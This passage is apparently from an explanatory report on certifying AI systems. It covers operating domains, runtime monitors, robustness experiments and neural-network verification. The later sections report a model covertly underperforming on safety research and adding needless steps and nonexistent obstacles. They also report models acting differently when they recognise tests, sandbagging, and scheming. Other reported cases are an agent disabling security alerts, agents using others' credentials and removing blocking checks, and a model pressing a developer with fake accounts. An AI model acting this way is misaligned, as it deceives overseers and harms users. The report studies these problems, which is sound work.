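4. If the model misses the sign in each picture independently with probability p, the probability of failure is the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down to 0.1, so the model must detect the sign in at least 90% of pictures.

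Under these assumptions, the system would miss only about one sign in 20,000, even though its model misses one picture in ten, an error rate that sounds too high for an aircraft.

If the assumption of independence fails, the system can miss far more signs than allowed. Suppose a model detects every sign in clear air and none in fog, and 10% of signs appear in fog. The model meets the 90% requirement exactly, but the system misses one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate. Pai recognises that consecutive pictures are not independent, and uses the formula only to set requirements. Engineers must then test the system on realistic sequences of pictures, partly to check that it meets the overall limit.

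The 90% figure also applies only to a stated mix of conditions, so it can become outdated if that mix drifts. Pai argues that the domain should include abnormal and extreme inputs from the start, and that a model's fragility under such inputs usually reflects a poorly defined domain.

### Choosing the harshest foreseeable conditions

For a motor, engineers can choose the highest temperature and the highest dose of radiation. The braking system's operating conditions have seven attributes with no common scale, and it isn't obvious whether thick fog at noon is harsher than drizzle at night. A rule based on the harshest conditions would need a method for ranking such combinations.

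One possibility is expert hazard analysis, in which a panel works out how each condition could lead to harm and picks the worst combinations. Experts can do this before any data exists and include new conditions, such as a type of scooter that has just gone on sale. But they can be confidently wrong, as Ariane's programmers were about the variables they left unprotected. They may also judge fog by how it affects their own eyes instead of how it affects the camera.

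Weather records allow a more objective choice. A standard could require tests at the level that visibility falls below only 1% of the time, and two laboratories with the same weather data would get the same number. But a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would spend about three million hours a year in worse visibility. Choosing a test level for a combination of attributes is harder. If three attributes are independent and each is at its 1% level, the combination occurs one time in a million, and a test there may be needlessly severe. If they tend to occur together, as cold, snow and darkness do, the combination is much more common. A distribution like Wiesbrock's could account for this, but weather stations don't record some attributes, such as dirt on car cameras. The rarest conditions are also not necessarily the most dangerous, since a system could fail in ordinary haze.

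The third option is to search for the combinations of conditions in which this system performs worst. A program runs the system in a simulator, changes the conditions a little, keeps the changes that make the system perform worse, and repeats. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) applies this kind of search to driving systems to find metamorphic failures, in which a change that should not matter alters what the car does.

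A search can find the thin haze that a panel and a weather record would both miss. However, it can stop at a bad combination without finding the worst one, and it may return a failure caused by a flaw in the simulator. It may also return cases that no system could handle, such as a person who appears ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* requires critical test cases to be ones the vehicle can handle. The worst combination also differs between products and can change whenever the developer retrains the model, so a standard could specify the search procedure but not the resulting conditions.

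The three methods work better together. Experts can choose the attributes, records can show which combinations are rare enough to exclude, and a search can look for the worst of the rest. Someone still has to decide how rare a combination must be to exclude it, and that depends as much on what risk is acceptable as on technical judgment.

### Runtime monitors

A declared domain offers little protection if nobody notices that the system has left it. Runtime monitors are meant to detect this. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A domain monitor compares measured conditions with the written limits, often using other sensors, such as a rain gauge or satellite positioning. An unfamiliar-input monitor compares each input with the training data. The third kind looks for signs of error in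 the model's internal signals or output.

A domain monitor and an unfamiliar-input monitor can give different results. A carnival in clear daylight may be well within a braking system's domain but unfamiliar if the training data contains nobody in costume. An input can also be familiar but outside the domain. In the data that Dario and colleagues used, about 36% of the training images were outside the declared domain, and the researchers had to remove those images.

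They tested simple versions of all three monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The table gives percentages of all 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model's internal signals | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
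| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors stopped about half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor, so most of the reduction came from using fewer images. The model was small, the standard for a correct answer was strict, and better monitors would probably do better. But the researchers conclude that such monitors still reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

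They then added artificial fog, blur and other damage to the images. The domain monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angle, so it could not detect any of this damage. A limit on fog is useful at runtime only if something on board measures fog. In the heaviest fog, the unfamiliar-input monitor stopped 96% of the errors but rejected almost 95% of all images. In the lightest fog, it stopped only 37% of the errors and let many more wrong answers through, so thin haze was more dangerous than thick fog in that respect.

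When a monitor misses a problem, the system keeps operating in conditions its certificate does not cover, and the driver has no reason to take over. False alarms also cause harm. Suppose a car spends 1% of its time outside the certified conditions, and its monitor detects 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it would give 95 correct warnings and 198 false ones, and many drivers would learn to ignore it.

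A monitor can respond more gradually. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their score, which falls as conditions move away from the recorded ones, to trigger an early warning or a reduced mode of operation before the system reaches the domain's boundary. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed current weather, light and speed into a probability model to estimate how much to trust the detector. With either method, a certifier would need test results from conditions just outside the domain.

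### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose language model has no obvious list of operating conditions. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a defined domain, such a model has too many possible uses for its risks to be evaluated. Khlaaf recommends a separate assessment for each intended use, and points out that aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

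For an agent, the conditions include its instructions, tools, permissions and the other software it works with. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that safe behaviour in text does not carry over to tool calls, so testing a model as a chatbot provides little evidence of how safely it will behave with access to a database.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes attaching a safety claim to one deployment. The claim specifies the model version, the surrounding software, the tools, the login credentials and the operating environment. It also specifies how independently the agent works, its purpose, which actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. A new model version, a more consequential type of action or the removal of an important control can void the claim.

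The conditions also include how people behave. If staff are supposed to approve every important action but always click "yes", Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more independent than its settings indicate.

Tools and permissions suit the method well because they form finite lists, and testers can cover pairs of them. Software can also block an unlisted tool, while a carmaker cannot prevent fog. The domain can include rules as well as physical limits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours.

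Sequences of actions are harder to cover. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences. Nobody can list them all, so *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests sampling from a declared set of conditions.

The method works worst for prompts and for the emails and web pages an agent reads. Text has no minimum or maximum, and two requests that differ by one word can require opposite responses. Hsu and colleagues list 52 uses in finance and expect more. They want an agent to recognise requests outside its domain. A market-research agent, for example, should refuse to act on a margin call, which is a demand that an investor put up more money. Recognising such requests requires interpreting language, and a model that does this can make mistakes.

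Some banks let staff build agents on a shared platform, where the tools can change from one session to the next. Hsu and colleagues think a single claim about everything such a platform does is too broad to mean much. They propose certifying limits instead, enforced by software that prevents any agent on the platform from exceeding a stated level of independence, taking forbidden types of action or reaching data outside its task. A platform certified this way could still host agents that do their permitted work badly.

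## Experiments that change the operating conditions

A field study can show that a system did worse in new conditions, but often not which condition was responsible. If a medical model fails at a new hospital, the cause may be different patients, different equipment or a different definition of the disease. In an experiment, researchers change one condition and keep everything else the same, so any drop in performance beyond chance comes from that change. The size of the drop measures the system's robustness, which is how well it maintains its performance or safety when conditions change.

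### Error rates and industrial safety levels

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) disputes both parts of the common claim that AI is brittle, meaning that it works well in familiar conditions and breaks in unfamiliar ones.

Lohn compares AI error rates with the safety levels that industries assign to equipment, which are stricter when a failure could do more harm. The table gives approximate failure rates for the levels in three standards: DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61508 for electronics in general.

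| Failures per hour | Aircraft | Cars | General electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | A | | |
| 10⁻⁸ | | D | 4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | B | B and C | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | | A | 2 |
| 10⁻⁵ | C | | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | D | | |

Lohn offers these numbers only as a rough guide. DO-178C warns that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of software errors the way they do for random hardware failures.

A carmaker assigns a level to a function by rating how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can keep control. A fault that could kill someone in a common situation gets level B if the driver can easily correct it and level D if the driver cannot. Unchanged software that was good enough to assist a driver may therefore not be good enough for a car without one.

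In 2020 the best image classifiers chose the right label almost 90% of the time on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Even with five guesses per photograph, they missed the right label more than 1% of the time. That error rate meets only the weakest of IEC 61508's levels for equipment rated by failures per use, which allows up to one failure in ten uses.

A camera system that runs continuously faces a much harder target. At ten pictures a second, it handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the weakest aviation level in the table, its error rate per picture could be at most

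10⁻³ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸

or one wrong picture in 36 million. The weakest level for cars is a thousand times stricter. Lohn concludes that AI has a reliability problem before it has a testing problem.

The calculation is too strict because it counts every wrong label as a failure of the whole system, and a braking system doesn't need to tell one breed of dog from another. Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft could tolerate a miss in one picture out of ten because it combined twelve pictures. Lohn notes that car engineers may build a level D function from two independent level B parts. But both arrangements rely on errors being independent, and fog or dirt affects every picture at once. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to any particular product until someone has measured how often its errors occur together in such conditions.

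### Pictures damaged by degrees

Lohn damaged each of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs in ten ways: three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch, and many small patches. He applied each kind of damage at ten strengths, then had five neural networks label the resulting 100,000 pictures. The networks had not been trained on this kind of damage, and Lohn did not adapt them to it. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

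Accuracy mostly fell gradually. Under one kind of blur, it declined almost linearly and then levelled off well above chance. Some other curves dropped more suddenly.

Lohn found that many small patches did more harm than one large patch that hid about the same share of the picture, which matters for snow and dirty lenses. In the previous section, the invented domain for the braking system required a lens that was "at least 90% clear". Lohn's result suggests that such a limit would also have to specify how the dirt is spread.

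The networks had different weaknesses. The closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19 performed well when brightness changed, while Inception and Xception performed well under noise. Inception did poorly when pictures became darker or brighter, but the related Xception was less affected, so an engineer cannot safely infer a network's worst condition from its family.

A gradual decline makes certification easier, because tests at a few strengths then give a fair idea of performance at the strengths in between, and the foreseeable-conditions rule requires much less testing. However, the smooth curve is an average over 1,000 pictures. On a single picture, a network can still go from right to wrong after a small change in strength, as with the pedestrians in haze.

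Lohn thought the decline was not starkly different from what people would show, but he didn't test people on these pictures. In an earlier experiment he cites, people outperformed networks under most kinds of damage. He also draws on published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. The table gives the percentage of words that the system and human listeners got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
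|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Indian accents | 22.9 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise | 21.6 | 11.8 |
| Simulated background noise | 42.6 | 31.3 |

Lohn calls the two declines comparable, which seems generous to the system. Between the newspaper recordings and those with real noise, the error rate for people a little more than doubled, while the system's rose sevenfold. In the last two rows, simulated noise caused about twice as many errors as real noise, so a system's laboratory result depends heavily on how the laboratory makes its noise. Another laboratory's simulated noise might be easier than real noise.

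Lohn proposes a separate set of safety levels for unfamiliar inputs. Certifiers would sort conditions into bands, from "in-distribution" to "very far" from the distribution, estimate how often each band occurs and set a required performance for each. Suppose 99% of a braking system's encounters with pedestrians are familiar and 1% are very unfamiliar. If the system may miss one in 10,000 familiar encounters and one in 100 unfamiliar ones, each kind would add about one miss per 10,000 encounters overall. The scheme lets certifiers accept worse performance in rare conditions without ignoring them. They would still need to know how often those conditions occur, and they would need a measure of unfamiliarity that corresponds to difficulty for the model.

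### Equal scores, unequal weaknesses

Lohn's tests resemble ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage to pictures, including artificial fog, snow and frost, at five strengths each. Because the damaged pictures are public and fixed, laboratories can compare their models on the same ones, and developers can also tune for them. Adding damaged pictures to the training data often helps, but Lohn warns that improving a model against one kind of damage may make it worse at handling another.

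In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google used ImageNet-C to demonstrate a problem they named underspecification. They trained 50 copies of the same network on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary ImageNet test, but their scores differed much more on some of the kinds of image damage in ImageNet-C.

Many solutions fit the training data about equally well. One trained copy of the model might recognise a pedestrian mainly by outline, and another mainly by the contrast between clothes and road. Both work in clear air and perform similarly on an ordinary test, but the copy that relies on contrast will do worse in haze.

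Retraining can already restart the count of failure-free hours, and the developer would have to repeat the stress tests too. A carmaker that retrains its braking model with the same data and code may get a version that scores the same in clear weather but differently in fog.

Lohn's five networks date from 2014 to 2016, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems, but damage of this kind remains a problem. In the 2026 runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, light artificial fog caused errors that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs mostly missed. American regulators also reported that some 2025 cars still had trouble braking in low light.

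### Agents with faulty tools and reworded requests

An agent's operating conditions include its tools and instructions, and experimenters can change both. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a collection of questions that may require browsing the web, running code or reading files. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds, and it succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors, such as incorrect answer keys, in the other 24.

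Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed one of three things:

- **Tool faults.** Calls to a tool could time out, return a server error or come back with incomplete data.
- **Formats.** Tools and data kept their content but changed their form. A flight's departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", for example, and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
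- **Wording.** Another model rewrote each request five times as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.

Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording requests lowered accuracy more, though the effect varied widely between models and the latest ones did modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that rewording did more harm, since a broken tool seems like a bigger obstacle than an informally worded request.

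The design of the fault test explains part of the result. A fault strikes each call with a probability of 20%, but in the published pseudocode, the program that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore reaches the agent in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2% of calls. Nine out of ten of these are timeouts, refusals or other plain errors, which an agent can easily notice. Incomplete, malformed or empty data, which might mislead it into a wrong refund, would reach it in about one call in 500. High scores on this test are good evidence that agents can work on a mostly healthy network, and weak evidence about one that keeps failing.

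The format test has three levels of severity, and the researchers used the middle one. The most severe level also shortens names, such as "flight_number" to "flt_no", and adds irrelevant text. The researchers acknowledge that their changes cover only some of the shifts agents meet in practice. A certifier applying the harshest-conditions rule could not rely on these scores.

The rewording result may err in the other direction. The stated checks on the rewritten requests removed stray formatting and anything shorter than ten characters. If a rewrite dropped a detail, such as the number of bags, the agent could fail because it lacked that information.

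Even under unchanged conditions, agents that could solve a task often failed it on some attempts, although the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it. For each task, they calculated a consistency score of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A certifier who ran each test once would not see this variation. The variation also makes small effects hard to measure, because one extra failure in a single round of 26 tasks lowers accuracy by almost four percentage points.

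Overall reliability, which here averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly over two years of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The study covers two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, so other combinations could give different results. Models newer than those tested are already in use.

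### What a ratio and an average can hide

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to changed formats with the ratio

R_env = min(Acc_pert / Acc_0, 1)

where Acc_0 is the agent's accuracy under normal conditions and Acc_pert its accuracy after the change. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% after the change, its score is 0.75. The "min" keeps an agent that happens to do better after the change from scoring above 1.

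The ratio is useful for comparing agents because it separates robustness from general ability, but it is less suited to a safety limit. In the example, the share of failed tasks doubled from 20% to 40%. An agent that dropped from 99.9% to 99% would score 0.99, even though its failures increased tenfold. An agent that completed only 10% of its tasks under both conditions would score a perfect 1.

Averaging results over several conditions hides more. Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks under normal conditions, and a laboratory tests them under ten changed conditions, including a database that writes the day before the month.

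| | Accuracy in nine conditions | Accuracy with day-first dates | Average accuracy | R_env from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0.90 |
| Agent B | 80% | 0% | 72% | 0.90 |

Agents A and B have the same average score across ten conditions. Agent A does slightly worse than before in all ten. Agent B does as well as before in nine but gets every task wrong in the tenth, where dates are written day first, so an airline that writes dates that way should not use it.

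A standard could use the worst ratio instead of the average, which would give Agent A 0.90 and Agent B zero. The lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low, so the laboratory would have to retest the worst-looking condition with fresh tasks before drawing a conclusion. If an agent truly succeeded 80% of the time in all ten conditions and attempted 26 tasks in each, its worst result would typically be about 68% by chance alone, for a ratio of 0.85.

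Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. In their airline tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

They also want benchmarks that generate new variations, with renamed fields or different fault rates, instead of using a fixed list of tasks. Euro NCAP's random checks on carmakers' predictions serve a similar purpose, because a developer can't tune a product to test points it doesn't know.

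### Tests that a model recognises

A motor in a steam chamber behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but some physical products that contain software behave differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and reduce their pollution while it ran. Engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could look for it. A language model, however, can detect a test without being programmed to, and its developer may not know how often this happens.

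Clues that a model is in a test environment include contradictory tool responses, made-up data, and obstacles that look deliberately placed, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Newer models are better at spotting these clues, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. An unchanged test therefore becomes less valid as models improve.

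According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that only this consistent behaviour, not whether the model recognises the test, would make test results trustworthy. Anthropic's audits go some way towards measuring the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal signals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how strongly those signals connect the recognition of a test to something the model did. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored six or more out of ten, compared with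 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this recognition made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A simple formula shows why that matters. Let r be the share of test cases that the model recognises, b₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and b₂ its rate in the cases it takes for real use. The laboratory then measures

r × b₁ + (1 − r) × b₂

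Suppose a model recognises 90% of test cases as tests, and misbehaves in 0.1% of those and 2% of the rest. The laboratory would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.29%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, its rate there would be 2%, about seven times as high.

Testers could look only at the cases that the model did not recognise as tests. But if the model recognised 95% of 1,000 cases, only 50 would remain, and with a true misbehaviour rate of 2%, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 50. Testers also have to know which cases the model recognised. They often look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of the subject, notes that an earlier Mythos model acted on its suspicion of being tested without any sign of it in that reasoning.

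In one comparison, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the nature of a test respected warnings more in real use than in similar test cases. How a model interprets the test seems to explain part of the gap. For example, a model that interprets it as a test of skill might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

In the same comparison, models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could rank models even though it gave the wrong failure rate. Similarly, the kidney models at the veterans' hospitals kept ranking patients well while their predicted risks became inaccurate. A ranking helps a buyer choose between two products, but certifying that a system stays within a fixed limit on failures requires an accurate failure rate.

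A model's ability to recognise tests also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training models to take fewer covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to their task. Covert actions fell from 13% of cases to 0.4% in one model, but OpenAI warned that the trained model might also have become better at recognising tests, which could account for some of the improvement.

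A more recent disagreement concerns an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. In the evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The two possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. The difference matters for a certificate because better training should carry over to real use, while good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not.

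Tests can also understate a model's abilities. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considered in its August 2026 risk report whether a model might deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on its own initiative or because someone had told it to.

One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. For agents, another model imitates the tools, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded responses. This removes many artificial cues, but an imitated tool can still give an inconsistent answer that reveals the simulation. Developers can also monitor models in real use, but several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI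 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### One task under two descriptions

In November 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment that changed only the apparent purpose of a task. Its GPT-6 Astra model had done poor work on some safety research without disclosing it. To investigate, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, one resembling AI safety research and the other AI capabilities research. The versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*).

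Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The ratio, calculated like R_env, is about 0.63. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two versions.

Rabanser and colleagues had also renamed things, for example changing "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and this had little effect on most of their agents. That is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's new names changed the apparent purpose of the work and theirs did not. A developer who tested Astra only on the capabilities version would have overestimated how much work it would do in a safety laboratory, and no technical difference would have explained the shortfall. The apparent purpose of a task is therefore one of the operating conditions for a system that interprets language.

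The paired design gives good evidence that the description caused the gap, because the technical content was the same within each pair. The reason for the gap is less certain. When OpenAI left out runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap shrank from six percentage points to five. When it also left out every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. That suggests the doubts were involved, but OpenAI didn't control which runs had doubts, and those runs may have differed in other ways, such as in how sensitive the task was.

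Further evidence comes from an instruction telling the model to be careful. It widened the gap by half, according to the OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Many developers would add such an instruction as a precaution and see no need to test it.

OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release. The motive matters less to a test's validity than the fact that the output looked like an honest attempt, because a tester who saw only the low score might have concluded that the task was too hard for the model.

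Earlier models showed little sign of this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. The findings don't conflict, because sabotage is a narrower category than poor work. The gap in Astra was close to zero early in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and then grew. A result from another model, or from an early version of the same model, may therefore not hold for the version a developer releases.

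### Conditions nobody thought to vary

OpenAI built its paired tasks only after some employees noticed in August 2026 that Astra was adding needless preliminary steps to safety work and reporting obstacles that did not exist. IT之家 reports that one researcher's project made no progress for days, then moved quickly after a switch to another model. The experiment could establish a cause because someone already suspected which condition to change.

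Image tests have the same limitation. Lohn varied blur, noise, brightness and obstruction, so his results provide no evidence about a camera mounted at the wrong angle or a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume. He also applied one kind of damage at a time, so a network that coped with darkness and noise separately might still fail on a dark, noisy picture. Methods such as hazard analysis and covering arrays can help testers choose conditions and combinations, but only from attributes that someone has listed.

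For agents, the condition missing from the tests may be ordinary. A user told one of OpenAI's own agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. Neither the instruction nor the alerts were unusual, and a laboratory looking for severe conditions would have had little reason to test them together.

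OpenAI now also uses other AI agents to look for such combinations. These agents change a task or its surroundings, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, removed checks that were blocking progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. Like a search for the worst driving conditions in a simulator, this method can show that a failure is possible but does not estimate how often it would occur in use. OpenAI turns some findings into fixed tests to compare models. These tests have to stay realistic enough that later models do not recognise them as tests.

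## Proofs and statistical bounds on failure

An experiment provides evidence about the inputs someone chose to try. A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody would think of testing. A statistical bound can put an upper limit on the failure rate over untried inputs, if the tests were a random sample of them. Someone still has to choose the set to cover or the population to sample, and neither result applies to inputs outside it.

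### Proving that no input breaks a rule

Formal verification starts with a set of inputs and a property that the system's output must have. A program then either proves that every input in the set produces an output with that property or finds a counterexample, an input that doesn't.

Researchers often try their methods on 45 small neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks. For example, the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. Testing could not establish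 this, because speed and distance vary continuously and each test checks only one combination.

Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. If engineers knew which units would receive negative numbers, the network would reduce to linear arithmetic, which standard methods could check quickly. But any unit's input may or may not be negative, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues show that checking such networks is NP-complete, so any exact method will probably be extremely slow on some cases. Their method avoids most of the combinations by considering a unit's two cases separately only when it cannot settle the unit another way.

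The best current tools calculate rough limits on a network's output and split the problem where those limits are too loose. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the output of a tiny network never exceeds 1.5. The network adds two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), where x lies between −1 and 1. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the rough limit on their sum is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. If the tool splits the range of x at zero, one of the units is always zero in each half, so the output is at most 1 and the claim is proved. A large network may need millions of such splits.

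### What the tools could prove in 2026

Research groups have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the contest, each of which had a time limit. It had won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues in *Clip-and-Verify*. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so building such tools probably takes much less work than it used to.

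The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the problem sets.

| Problem set | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Reworded sentences | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Hard set of photographs | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025 the time limit was about two minutes per problem, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The property was false in a quarter of these problems, and each counterexample gives the developer a situation to correct or exclude.

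The hard set exaggerates the difficulty because its designer deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Such failures made up only 5% of the 60,000 problems the set came from.

Larger networks are generally harder to verify, partly because the tools run out of memory. Duong reports in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that splitting a network's proof into parts let a tool verify nearly seven times as many problems. But size is only one obstacle. VGG-16, one of the networks that Lohn damaged with blur and noise, has 138 million weights. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on it, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. The same tool settled only 125 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. Language models, which have billions of weights, are usually transformers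 too.

A certifier also has to trust the tool. The 2025 contest included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so the property in each was false. The results list two tools as having "verified" 12 and 18 of them, which Kaulen and colleagues would regard as a likely sign of bugs. They also found counterexamples that broke the property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not quite hold for the network running on a car's chip. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

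### Small pixel changes and real fog

Most proofs about images cover one photograph and every picture close to it. "Close" usually means that no pixel's brightness changes by more than a few steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The largest change allowed in the hard set was eight steps.

Fog changes a picture much more than that. In a common model of fog, a pixel's new brightness is

t × (old brightness) + (1 − t) × (brightness of the fog), with t = e^(−3d/V)

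where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat of brightness 40 stands 30 metres from the car, in fog of brightness 200. If visibility is 150 metres, the limit in the domain invented earlier for the braking system, t is about 0.55 and the coat's brightness rises to 112. That is a change of 72 steps. An eight-step proof would cover this coat only if visibility were above about 1,750 metres, and meteorologists speak of fog only below 1,000.

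An eight-step proof also covers countless patterns of faint noise that no weather produces, and making a network withstand all of them reduces its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be provably robust. On a standard collection of small photographs, a network trained for two-step changes labelled 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label safe for 66%. For eight-step changes, the figures were 57% and 35%.

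A better approach is to define the set by a physical quantity, as the ACAS Xu properties do. An engineer could put the fog formula in front of the network, so that the input becomes the fog's density, and then try to prove that the car detects the pedestrian at every density up to a limit. The proof would cover evenly spread fog, but not patchy fog or the glow around headlights.

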